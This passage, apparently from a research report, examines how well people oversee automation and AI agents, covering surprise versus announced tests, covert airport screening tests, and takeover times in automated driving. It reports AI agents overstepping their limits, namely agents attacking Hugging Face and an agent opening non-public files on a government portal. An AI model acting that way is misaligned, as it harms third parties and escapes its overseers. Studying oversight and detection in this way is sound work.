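| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 42% | 57% |
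| Recognised the fault | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the fault | 28% | 51% |

Almost all participants did some checking in both rounds, so a record of their activity would have made their oversight look excellent. But many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Participants' confidence was no better as a measure of oversight. They failed to fix the silent fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

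*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that when people checking agents that operate a computer accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Participants failed to fix 72% of silent faults in the first round and 49% in the second. Foreknowledge probably explains part of the improvement. One participant said that the first results had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. A study that tested only people who had already seen their first results would have understated the failure rate by a factor of about 1.5. Averaging the two rounds gives 61%, which hides the difference between them, just as averaging drivers' first and later takeovers does.

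Even the first round was not a true surprise trial, because four of the six tasks contained a fault and participants had to rate their own thoroughness after each one. Some had also just seen the agent fail. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, a test with frequent faults keeps its participants unusually alert, and they would detect fewer faults after a week of correct code.

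Other features of the study could have lowered detection. The code wasn't part of the participants' own projects, and one participant said the tasks felt unimportant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, so a team of experienced engineers might do better than the average. The choice of faults mattered even more, with the share fixed ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The 28% figure is therefore not a general detection rate, but the study is good evidence that neither activity nor confidence is a reliable measure of detection.

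### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, while it worked rather than after it finished. *Dark patterns* are web designs that manipulate users, for example by ticking a consent box in advance or hiding a condition in small print. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. The tasks included shopping and signing up for a service, and each contained one of 16 dark patterns.

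The supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording, let it play on to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about dark patterns, but a questionnaire after every task asked about manipulative features of the page, so they had a strong hint from the second task onwards.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Supervision raised the avoidance rate for ten patterns, made no difference for four and lowered it for two.

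These averages make the supervisors look better than they were. When Tang and colleagues earlier ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The human decision therefore mattered most in those five.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
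| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

On average, supervisors avoided these five patterns 54% of the time, compared with 98% for the other 11. Each row's percentage is based on about 11 people, so differences between individual rows may be due to chance.

People can also avoid a manipulation without detecting it. Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page.

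The setting probably raised avoidance overall. Every page was manipulative, the sessions lasted only about an hour, and participants lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a real user who stops the agent still has to buy the product. But participants used fictional personal details, so they had less reason to protect them. They also watched a recording of the agent, so they couldn't redirect it, and eight said they had to keep switching between its plan and its actions and often missed some of the actions.

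### Delays of days and weeks

Participants in these experiments had the agent's work in front of them. A safety assessment that relies on prompt human intervention also relies on someone looking, and two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take for anyone to look.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to its August technical report. In the other incident, an agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

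These incidents became known because something went wrong, not because anyone was testing an oversight system, and there is no matching count of the times when staff stopped an agent promptly. The nine days and six weeks are also not strictly response times, because the first sign may have been available much earlier or later than the dates suggest.

They are still enough to reject the default assumption that people will step in quickly. A risk model that allowed one hour for a person to step in would have been wrong by a factor of about 200 for the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who assumes an hour should have to show who will be watching, what will alert them, and how often they have responded within that time.

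### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
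- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Some of the measures can be built into the product, and others are left to the organisation that uses it. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time. A stop button could satisfy its wording even if the agent's actions took effect faster than anyone could press it, although such oversight arguably isn't effective.

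These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that an agent is high-risk only if certain product-safety laws cover it or its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general coding agent that deletes a company's files may well fall outside Article 14.

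*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the supervisor has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have supervisors monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions.

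Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one without having effective oversight. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need specialists in human behaviour, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, such as after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

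The programming experiment shows a weakness in that suggestion. Its participants had heard that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, they could inspect and edit everything, and the agent did nothing irreversible. They would have met many of the items on a plausible checklist, yet they failed to fix 72% of the silent faults in the first round. The checklist result would have been clear, so nobody would have ordered the empirical test. For systems that can do serious harm, it would be safer to require some measurement of detection whatever the checklist result.

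*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes evidence for agents whose actions need human approval that includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted proposals that are materially wrong, which the system blocks from taking effect. For agents that hand over control only in certain situations, the evidence includes how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and how long they take to be competently in control. The second time would help identify supervisors who press a button promptly without understanding what the agent has done.

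The planted proposals would have to arrive unannounced, because a company that wants to pass will brief its staff before a test it knows about.

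## Designing tests in which the operator is not forewarned

Participants can expect a failure even when they do not know when it will come, because they pick up clues from the briefing, the practice session, the questionnaires and any earlier failure. Researchers can remove most of these clues by careful design, but people who have agreed to take part in a study will still suspect that something is going to happen.

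### From recruitment to the first failure

Researchers should recruit people like the eventual users, because developers and test specialists know how a system usually fails and what its tests usually involve. The 737 MAX simulator test might not have recorded the 16-second response if all the pilots had been certification pilots. Researchers should also exclude anyone who has taken part in a similar test. Even then, volunteers may be more careful, or keener on the technology, than people who would never volunteer.

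Participants should get only the training that real users get, which removes foreknowledge of what to do. If most owners of a car never practise taking over from the automation, a practice takeover an hour before the test makes participants better prepared than owners. People also remember a lesson better after an hour than after six months. Researchers can test people weeks after training them, but few studies can wait as long as an owner might go between reading the manual and needing it.

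A neutral cover story hides what the study is about. Telling participants that it measures ride comfort, for example, explains the cameras and the long drive without mentioning failures. The story is more convincing if the researchers actually collect comfort ratings. Questions about trust or safety have to wait until the end because they would reveal the purpose. Some participants will guess it anyway, so the researchers should ask everyone what they suspected before revealing it. They should not simply drop the people who say they guessed. Someone who has just braked in time may sincerely believe that they expected the failure, and excluding such people would make the failure rate look too high.

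The session also has to run long enough for participants to relax. Researchers can use a pilot study to measure the share of time people spend looking at the road in each five-minute period, then schedule the failure for after that share stops falling. The Gothenburg track study allowed 30 minutes. A long session removes the extra alertness of the first few minutes, but it can't reproduce the trust that builds over months of trouble-free driving.

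An unusually light workload is a less obvious clue, because a volunteer with nothing to do except watch the automation will conclude that watching it is important. Drivers should therefore be free to do whatever people normally do in that car, and nurses should have other patients to look after. But a task set by the experimenter is never quite the same as the participant's own work, and a simulator lacks everyday pressures such as being late for a meeting.

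Some random schedules hide the timing of a failure from participants better than others. Suppose the failure is certain to happen at some point in a 60-minute session, with every minute equally likely. The chance that it comes in the next minute is 1.7% at the start. After 50 uneventful minutes it is 10%, so a participant who suspects a failure has good reason to pay more attention. Keeping the chance at 1.7% in every minute avoids this, because the time already spent waiting then gives no information about when the failure will come.

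With a constant chance of failure, about 37% of one-hour sessions end without one. These sessions are useful because participants can no longer be sure that a failure will happen, though they may still think one much more likely than on an ordinary drive.

Finally, researchers should report each person's first critical event separately, because people who have seen one failure respond much better to the next, as the students in Padua did. Any earlier sign that the automation can fail, such as a fault during practice or a technical problem in a trial, also forewarns people. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a first event, and they must include the people who never responded.

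### Randomly assigned notice

Researchers can also measure the effect of foreknowledge directly. They recruit one group of operators, assign each person at random to receive advance notice or none, and put everyone through the same session with the same failure. The notice should match what participants knew in the safety test under examination, for example that the car will at some point fail to brake for a stationary vehicle. Random assignment spreads skill, age and experience evenly between the two groups, apart from chance differences. The inflation factor due to notice is then

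failure rate without notice / failure rate with notice

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 6 fail with notice and 30 without. Failure is then 5 times as common without notice, but the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 6 failures in the group with notice. The difference between the groups is more precise, at 24 percentage points with a plausible range of 14 to 34. It can also still be used if nobody with notice fails, which would leave the factor undefined. Showing that notice matters, without measuring how much, takes fewer people. If the true failure rates were 6% and 30%, about 40 people per group would be enough four times out of five.

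This experiment measures only part of the total error:

real-use rate / rate with notice = (real-use rate / rate without notice) × (rate without notice / rate with notice)

The experiment measures the second fraction. The first is probably above 1, because even participants who get no warning know they are in a study. In that case, the measured factor is a lower limit on the true one. But a simulator can also make people careless, which would push the first fraction below 1.

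A third group could hear only a general warning that the system has limits, like the one that did not prevent crashes in the 2018 test-track study. The experiment with airline pilots in familiar and unfamiliar emergencies came close to this design. But the circumstances of the emergencies changed along with the pilots' expectations, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### What one surprise per person costs

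If each of n people provides one surprise trial and nobody fails, the highest true failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If all n people in a test succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a run of n successes would happen only 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3 divided by n. For 60 people it is 4.9%, so a study in which all 60 drivers avoid the obstacle is compatible with about one driver in twenty hitting it on the road.

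The table gives the approximate number of people needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

| Failures in the test | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |

A good system can easily fail such a demonstration through bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance that 300 people all succeed is 22%. Testing 630 people and allowing two failures raises the chance of passing to 39%. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a failure rate far below the limit or a much larger test.

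Some sessions end without a failure, so researchers must run more sessions than the number of surprise trials they need. With the constant chance of failure described above, they need about 475 one-hour sessions to obtain 300 surprise trials. A large car company can afford that, but an aircraft manufacturer would have to recruit several hundred airline pilots and test each one in a full-flight simulator. No one is likely to do this for every type of failure.

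Repeated trials are popular because they are much cheaper. Thirty people who each face ten failures also provide 300 events, with a tenth of the recruitment. But only 30 of those are first events. If none of the 30 ends badly, the true rate of bad outcomes in first events could still be as high as 9.5%. The other 270 involve practised operators and aren't independent, since one inattentive person can account for several bad outcomes. Repeated trials are good value for comparing two warning sounds, but they can't show that the first silent failure of an owner's car will end safely.

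### Fake bombs in real luggage

Employers can weaken the warning that comes with consent by testing people during their ordinary work. Staff agree once to occasional tests, then work for weeks or months without knowing which cases are real. The mammograms inserted into a hospital's normal workload were a test of this kind, and airports run such tests on a much larger scale.

*Threat image projection*, or TIP, adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. TIP tests people working without AI, but the method would suit any job in which people look for rare problems on a screen.

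TIP also changes screeners' working conditions. Real bombs almost never appear, but the projected images permanently raise the base rate of threats, so screeners have a reason to keep looking.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether TIP scores predict how well screeners detect real objects. They analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

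Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing. If an average screener passes 79% of covert tests, one who scores a standard deviation above average would pass roughly 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation below would pass roughly 72%. This is reasonably strong evidence that TIP can separate better screeners from worse ones. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

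However, TIP scores are too high to use as detection rates. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected projections more often than real objects, and warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of actual threats. Many projections are easier to detect, and in earlier research screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Foreknowledge is probably not the main reason for the difference, because screeners knew about both kinds of test.

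There is less evidence that TIP improves detection. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but this may only be because screeners became familiar with the images. Each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 images, showing some 250 objects from four angles. A screener who saw the average of 345 projections every six months would have seen each object about five times in four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, which slows this learning but doesn't stop it. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images faster once average scores approach 90%.

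As with the threshold problem in mammography, a screener can also get a high hit rate by pressing the button too readily. The airport's data did not include usable false-alarm rates, so a cautious screener and a skilled one could have the same score.

TIP may even teach screeners who have only ever seen projected bombs to treat a suspicious object as harmless when the machine does not identify it as a projection. Covert tests with real objects counteract this habit and also cover searches by hand, which TIP cannot test.

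### Covert tests and tip-offs

A covert test surprises staff only if nobody warns them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs screening at most American airports, has repeatedly had trouble with this. Its local staff ran roughly 6,500 covert tests a year, and in 2015 the agency paid a contractor to repeat the same type of test at 40 airports. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

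The officials already suspected that local tests weren't staying secret, because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, managers struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. One small airport used new recruits and people from the National Guard and the FBI as testers.

This is the closest thing to an experiment comparing announced and unannounced tests in a working system. But nobody assigned tests at random to local staff or the contractor, the two sets of tests took place at different times, and the results are classified. We know that advance notice inflates the results, but not by how much.

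AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) reports that a federal inspector general found screeners at the San Francisco and Jackson, Mississippi, airports had been warned about covert tests in 2003 and 2004.

In April 2006, the same inspector general's office was testing access controls at 14 airports. After the third airport's test, a TSA communications office emailed about 388 TSA staff under the heading "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described the testers' methods, including boarding passes with altered dates, and said that a white woman was carrying an identity card with an Asian woman's photograph. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, including four based at airports still to be tested. No one told the inspector general about the email. These details come from the DHS Office of Inspector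 General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009).

The TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests, pointing out that the warning had started with airport police and that the duty officer who forwarded it had not meant it as a tip-off. The inspector general replied that nobody had reported the supposed impostors to the FBI or the police, which would have been the obvious response to a real threat. Investigators did not measure whether the email helped any screener. But the testers lost the chance to change their methods or personnel for the remaining 11 airports, so those results were suspect whatever the sender intended.

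Warnings can distort the average considerably even if they precede only some of the tests. Suppose screeners miss 40% of items normally and 5% when someone has warned them. If half the tests leak, the measured miss rate is 22.5% and the inflation factor is about 1.8. An analyst can't correct this without knowing how many tests leaked. Leaks also distort comparisons between airports, because an airport with more leaks appears to have better screeners.

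GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) describes how TSA's inspection office later tried to prevent leaks. Its testers had detailed cover stories for their travel. They told the airport's security director only immediately before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads between checkpoints. An airport, like a person, can therefore provide only a few surprise trials per visit. The office also discarded results from officers it had already tested with the same item. It had to write down such rules before testing began, so that nobody could drop results to get a particular answer.

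Tests by local staff remained a problem at checkpoints. In 2017 and 2018, their results for checked baggage were consistently close to those of visiting teams from headquarters, but their checkpoint results were not. GAO (2019) told Congress that one possible reason was that the local test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint during the test. By then, security directors' annual evaluations included the gap between local and visiting teams' results. This is a sensible incentive because warning the screeners raises only the local result, which widens the gap.

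Keeping tests secret also doesn't guarantee that they cover the right mix of events. The agency's 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers. Of the 30 scenarios that local staff and visiting teams used in 2017, GAO found that only one tested such a lane.

Tests of airport checkpoints by outsiders have produced poor results. In 2015, auditors without special training tested eight airports, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling". Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time. These tests cover the whole checkpoint, so the failures can't all be blamed on operators.

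The failure rate also depends heavily on how well the testers hide the item. After adjusting for other differences, Buser and colleagues found that the odds of detection at the European airport were about one-eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. If screeners find 90% of items in the simplest tests, they would find about 52% in the most complex ones. A covert failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers chose the difficulty.

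Even a well-run covert test improves nothing if its results don't reach people who can act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from recent undercover tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the final report, the agency had not formally responded.

### Unannounced drills

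A drill can test a whole organisation's response instead of one person's. A hospital might blank the screen of its patient-monitoring software for an hour while a second team watches the patients, and time how long staff take to notice and return to manual checks. A company that uses AI agents could plant a harmless record of a forbidden action in its logs and wait for someone to report it.

An announced drill would measure how quickly the second company's engineers can investigate a record they are already looking for. That could take an hour even if, in normal use, nobody opened the logs for a week. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a drill that started with everyone at their desks would have missed much of that kind of delay.

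Drills provide very little data. An organisation that passes one every month for a year has 12 successes, and that record is still consistent with a true failure rate of 22%. Staff who have been through many drills may also mistake a real alarm for another drill. Whoever runs the drill needs a way to stop it at once if a real emergency begins.

### Deception and danger

In a surprise test, researchers withhold information from participants and may also mislead them with a cover story. Ethics committees normally expect researchers to explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Letting them withdraw is fair, but it can bias the result. If 30 of 100 people fail and 10 of them withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the measured failure rate falls from 30% to 22%. Researchers should at least report how many people withdrew.

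Debriefing can also forewarn operators who have not yet taken the test. In a workplace with 40 operators, the first few to be debriefed will probably tell the others. Researchers can ask them to keep quiet, or can delay debriefing until everyone has taken the test, but someone who believes they nearly killed a pedestrian should not have to wait a month to learn that it was a dummy.

A surprise failure may endanger people who never agreed to take part in the test. No responsible tester would make a car fail without warning on a public road, so such failures belong in a simulator or on a closed track. Some jobs allow a harmless substitute, like the command in Anthropic's experiment that could not run. But a fake patient record planted as a test can still take a nurse's attention away from a real patient.

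Testers also face danger, especially when they carry an imitation bomb past armed police, so a few people have to know about the test in advance. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, an older description of its methods, the agency told local police on the morning of a test and local managers only after it had started. The inspector general's office warned security directors earlier, partly out of courtesy, and asked them not to tell other managers. Every additional person who knows makes a leak more likely, so testers should tell only those who need to know for safety reasons.

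A single surprise test provides too little data to justify consequences for an individual. American law requires screeners who fail a covert test to retrain before they return to that duty, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Yet screeners in the European study had only about 2.5 covert tests each over four years. For TIP scores that carry individual consequences, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Reaching 0.9 took 357 projections per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, but no screener saw 728 in that last half-year. Surprise tests are much better for estimating how often a workforce fails than for deciding who should lose pay. Using them for punishment also gives colleagues a reason to warn one another.

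### Representative operators and announced tests

American military testing distinguishes developmental tests, which check whether a system meets its technical requirements, from operational tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on testing AI for the US Air Force, describes operational tests as measuring how well a system accomplishes a mission when "representative personnel" use it in its planned environment. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for some of this work to start earlier, with developmental tests of how people and machines work together and of *calibrated trust*, meaning that users trust the system about as much as its performance deserves. Testing these earlier is meant to help developers avoid expensive changes later.

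Both documents support recruiting realistic operators, but "representative personnel" refers only to who the operators are. A typical crew that learned on the morning of the test which sensor would fail could still count as representative. A test plan should therefore also state what the crew will know about the test and when they will learn it.

Announced tests remain the right choice for finding out whether a response is possible. Surprise adds nothing when an engineer wants to know whether a pilot can physically move a control against the air loads, or whether a driver can reach the brake from a reclined seat. The TSA's annual proficiency review is a reasonable use of an announced test because it checks whether officers know how to search a bag or pat down a passenger. In 2015 the agency allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at practical tasks, partly to reduce anxiety,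 and pass rates rose. An officer who passes on the third try has shown that they can do the search, but a covert test is needed to find out whether they do it properly at the end of a long shift.

An announced test is also a cheap way to reject a bad design early. If 10 of 20 forewarned drivers can't stop in time, the manufacturer can change the warning or the brakes without first recruiting 300 people for an unannounced test.

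## Replacing assumed response times with measured ones

A car maker might run one surprise test with 300 drivers, but it can't repeat that test for every speed, distance and kind of hazard. Engineers will therefore keep simulating operators, and the results will depend on the response times they choose. To base those times on evidence, an analyst needs recordings of operators in real use, a rule for when a response time begins and ends, a count of the people who never responded, a distribution fitted to the rest, and some incidents held back to check the result.

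Often no suitable recordings exist, but the analyst can still work out how slow operators would have to be for the safety claim to fail. In the braking example with the obstacle 75 m ahead, a median response time just 0.08 s longer than the 0.7 s of forewarned drivers is enough to make a claim that at most 10% of drivers crash false.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Two analysts can get different response times from the same recording. The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* explains that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the moment the driver first touches the controls, such as by putting a hand on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than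 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

Response time can be measured up to when the driver puts a hand on the wheel or up to when the driver switches off the automation, and the difference can be large. On the Gothenburg test track, drivers switched off the automation roughly two seconds after putting a hand on the wheel. A simulation can use either definition if it also allows a realistic time for the steps the driver still has to take after the measured response.

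Choosing when to start timing a response is harder if the automation fails without a warning. The analyst has to pick a sign that action was needed, such as the gap to the car ahead beginning to shrink at a certain rate, or use surprise-based timing, as in Waymo's reference driver. The analyst should choose the rule before looking at the response times and use the same rule in the simulation. If timing starts one second later in the recordings than in the simulation, every simulated operator will respond one second too early.

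### Slow responses and missing ones

Average response times leave out drivers who never responded, and near-crash datasets also leave out drivers who braked too late to avoid a crash. The remaining drivers can look much quicker than drivers in general.

In the braking example, about 27% of the surprised drivers braked within the 1.21 s available. If an analyst included only those drivers, the median response time would be about 1.0 s instead of 1.5 s.

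If a driver had not responded by the moment of impact, the analyst should keep that driver in the data and record that the response would have taken longer than the time available. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, and standard methods can fit a distribution to data that include such observations. The analyst should separately count operators who would never have responded, however long they had, because the basic formula needs both the share of operators who act and the response times of those who do.

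The analyst should fit a separate distribution of response times to each kind of event. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* tabulates results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), in which young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 s to take over in light traffic and 3.52 s in dense traffic. A single distribution fitted to both conditions would make the simulated drivers respond too quickly in dense traffic. The chance of responding at all can also depend on the event, as in Londner and Moss's model of pilots.

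### Simulating every part of the distribution

The simulation should draw a new response for each run instead of using the median every time. *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2019) showed what difference this makes for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In one encounter, two aircraft flew level on crossing paths and would have collided without intervention. The table shows the vertical distance between the aircraft as they passed, with a near-final version of ACAS Xa on both.

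| What varied between runs | Average separation | Separation not reached in the worst 0.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | 1,025 ft | – |
| Sensor errors | 906 ft | 650 ft |
| Sensor errors and how pilots carried out the advisory | 951 ft | 653 ft |
| The same, with an 80% chance of following each advisory | 916 ft | 0 ft |

The last three rows each come from 1,000 runs. Allowing pilots to ignore advisories reduced the average separation by only 35 ft, but in the worst runs the aircraft had no vertical separation. Varying the pilots' delay, acceleration and vertical speed made almost no difference to the worst runs.

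The worst 0.5% is only about five runs, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. With TCAS II, the last figure was 458 ft instead of 0. Stroeve and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the two systems from these examples. But someone who ran only the single simulation would have seen a miss of over 1,000 ft and had no reason to look further.

### Incidents kept back for checking

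A model will usually fit the incidents used to build it, so it needs testing on others, preferably involving different people. The analyst can replace the real operator in each of these incidents with the simulated one, as Olleja and colleagues did with near-crashes, and compare how often the two respond too late. Suppose the model predicts 12 late responses in 40 incidents (30%), but the real operators were late in 20. If the model were right, the chance of 20 or more late responses would be less than 1%. Fourteen late responses would be unsurprising, although 40 incidents are too few to rule out a true rate of 45%.

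Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, recommend checking which manoeuvre a simulated driver makes before checking how precisely the driver makes it. A simulated car may stay within a metre or two of the real car's path and still hit a vehicle in the next lane, so a small average error does not rule out a crash. They tested a model that automated cars could use to predict what nearby human drivers will do. Researchers had fitted this type of model to recorded driving but had not checked its predictions against real traffic. It chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions. A model of drivers taking over from automation could fail in the same way if nobody checks it, though this study did not test one.

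They also advise against hand-picking incidents, and prefer recordings from drones or roadside cameras, because drivers who know about a camera in their car may behave differently. For takeovers, however, a drone can't show whether the automation was on or where the driver was looking. A camera inside the car is probably worth using despite the risk that drivers will behave slightly better, especially if it records for months.

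### Simulator times and road times

A driving simulator has *absolute validity* if people take as long to respond in it as they do on the road. It has *relative validity* if it correctly shows which of two conditions produces slower responses and roughly by how much, even if all its times are too long or too short. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two warning sounds, but putting the times directly into a safety calculation requires absolute validity.

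*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 others who drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the system prompted the driver to take control or hand it back to the automation. There was no emergency, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
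| Range covered by the middle half of takeover times | 1.63 s | 1.16 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control back | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Takeovers took 48% longer in the simulator than on the road, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. A designer who used the simulator times would err on the side of caution, giving drivers more time than these road drivers needed.

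Eriksson and colleagues think that the greater danger on the road explains most of the difference, but the experiment can't separate that effect from other differences between the groups. The road drivers also had extra training and more experience of driver assistance. They could take over by braking, steering or pushing a lever, while those in the simulator had to press a button on a touch screen.

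The researchers also concluded that there was strong evidence of relative validity, because takeover times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. However, they calculated this after sorting both sets of times from fastest to slowest. Any two lists of varying numbers correlate positively after sorting, so the result shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, not that the simulator ranks conditions correctly. In the study's only comparison that could test the ranking, taking control was slower than handing it back in the simulator but slightly faster on the road. The difference on the road was only 0.1 s and may be due to chance, so relative validity is weakly supported but not refuted.

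The slowest takeovers also show the danger of fitting a curve to typical responses. A lognormal distribution that matches the median and middle half of the road times has a log standard deviation of about 0.28. It gives a takeover a chance of less than one in 100 million of lasting 15 s or more, yet one of the roughly 140 takeovers did. That driver may have been waiting for a convenient moment. Even so, an analyst estimating how often people are very slow has to check the fitted curve against the slowest responses as well as the typical ones.

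### Takeovers in everyday driving

Even response times measured on public roads can come from unrepresentative operators. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported that its professional test drivers had an average response time of 0.84 s across 272 failures of its automated cars. Car owners are not paid to watch for failures, so they could respond much more slowly.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* covers more ordinary use. It describes 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models with Level 2 automation. Some of the recordings come from the researchers' area around Tampa, Florida, and others from drivers who volunteered them. Each recording runs from 10 s before the automation switched off to 10 s after. About 60% show drivers turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. The researchers excluded these,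 along with unclear cases, and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car.

In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, drivers began the action before the automation switched off. The median lead across all braking and steering takeovers was 0.08 s, though the lead depends partly on how each car's automation is designed to switch off.

In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the automation switched off. The researchers say this delay does not measure a driver's reaction, though it resembles a brake response time. The delay also depends on how hard the driver braked and what the car ahead did.

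These measurements are still useful for building a simulation, because they show that danger often increases after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still getting closer to the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. A simulation should therefore continue until the conflict is over, rather than count the driver's first action as success.

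Emergencies are rare in these data. The time to collision fell below 2 s in 142 (about 4%) of the 3,662 takeovers with a usable measurement in the group screened for danger. In most of the others, the driver probably had some choice about when to act. These calm takeovers can make emergency responses look either faster or slower than they are, because a driver who plans to take over may already have a foot on the brake, while one who sees no urgency may wait several seconds.

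The data also contain no drivers who failed to take over, because each recording centres on a takeover. Researchers therefore cannot estimate a non-response rate from such recordings, however many they collect. They would have to search continuous recordings for every event that needed a response, such as the car ahead braking hard, whether or not the driver acted. The study likewise notes that estimating the absolute probability of a takeover would require continuous driving data.

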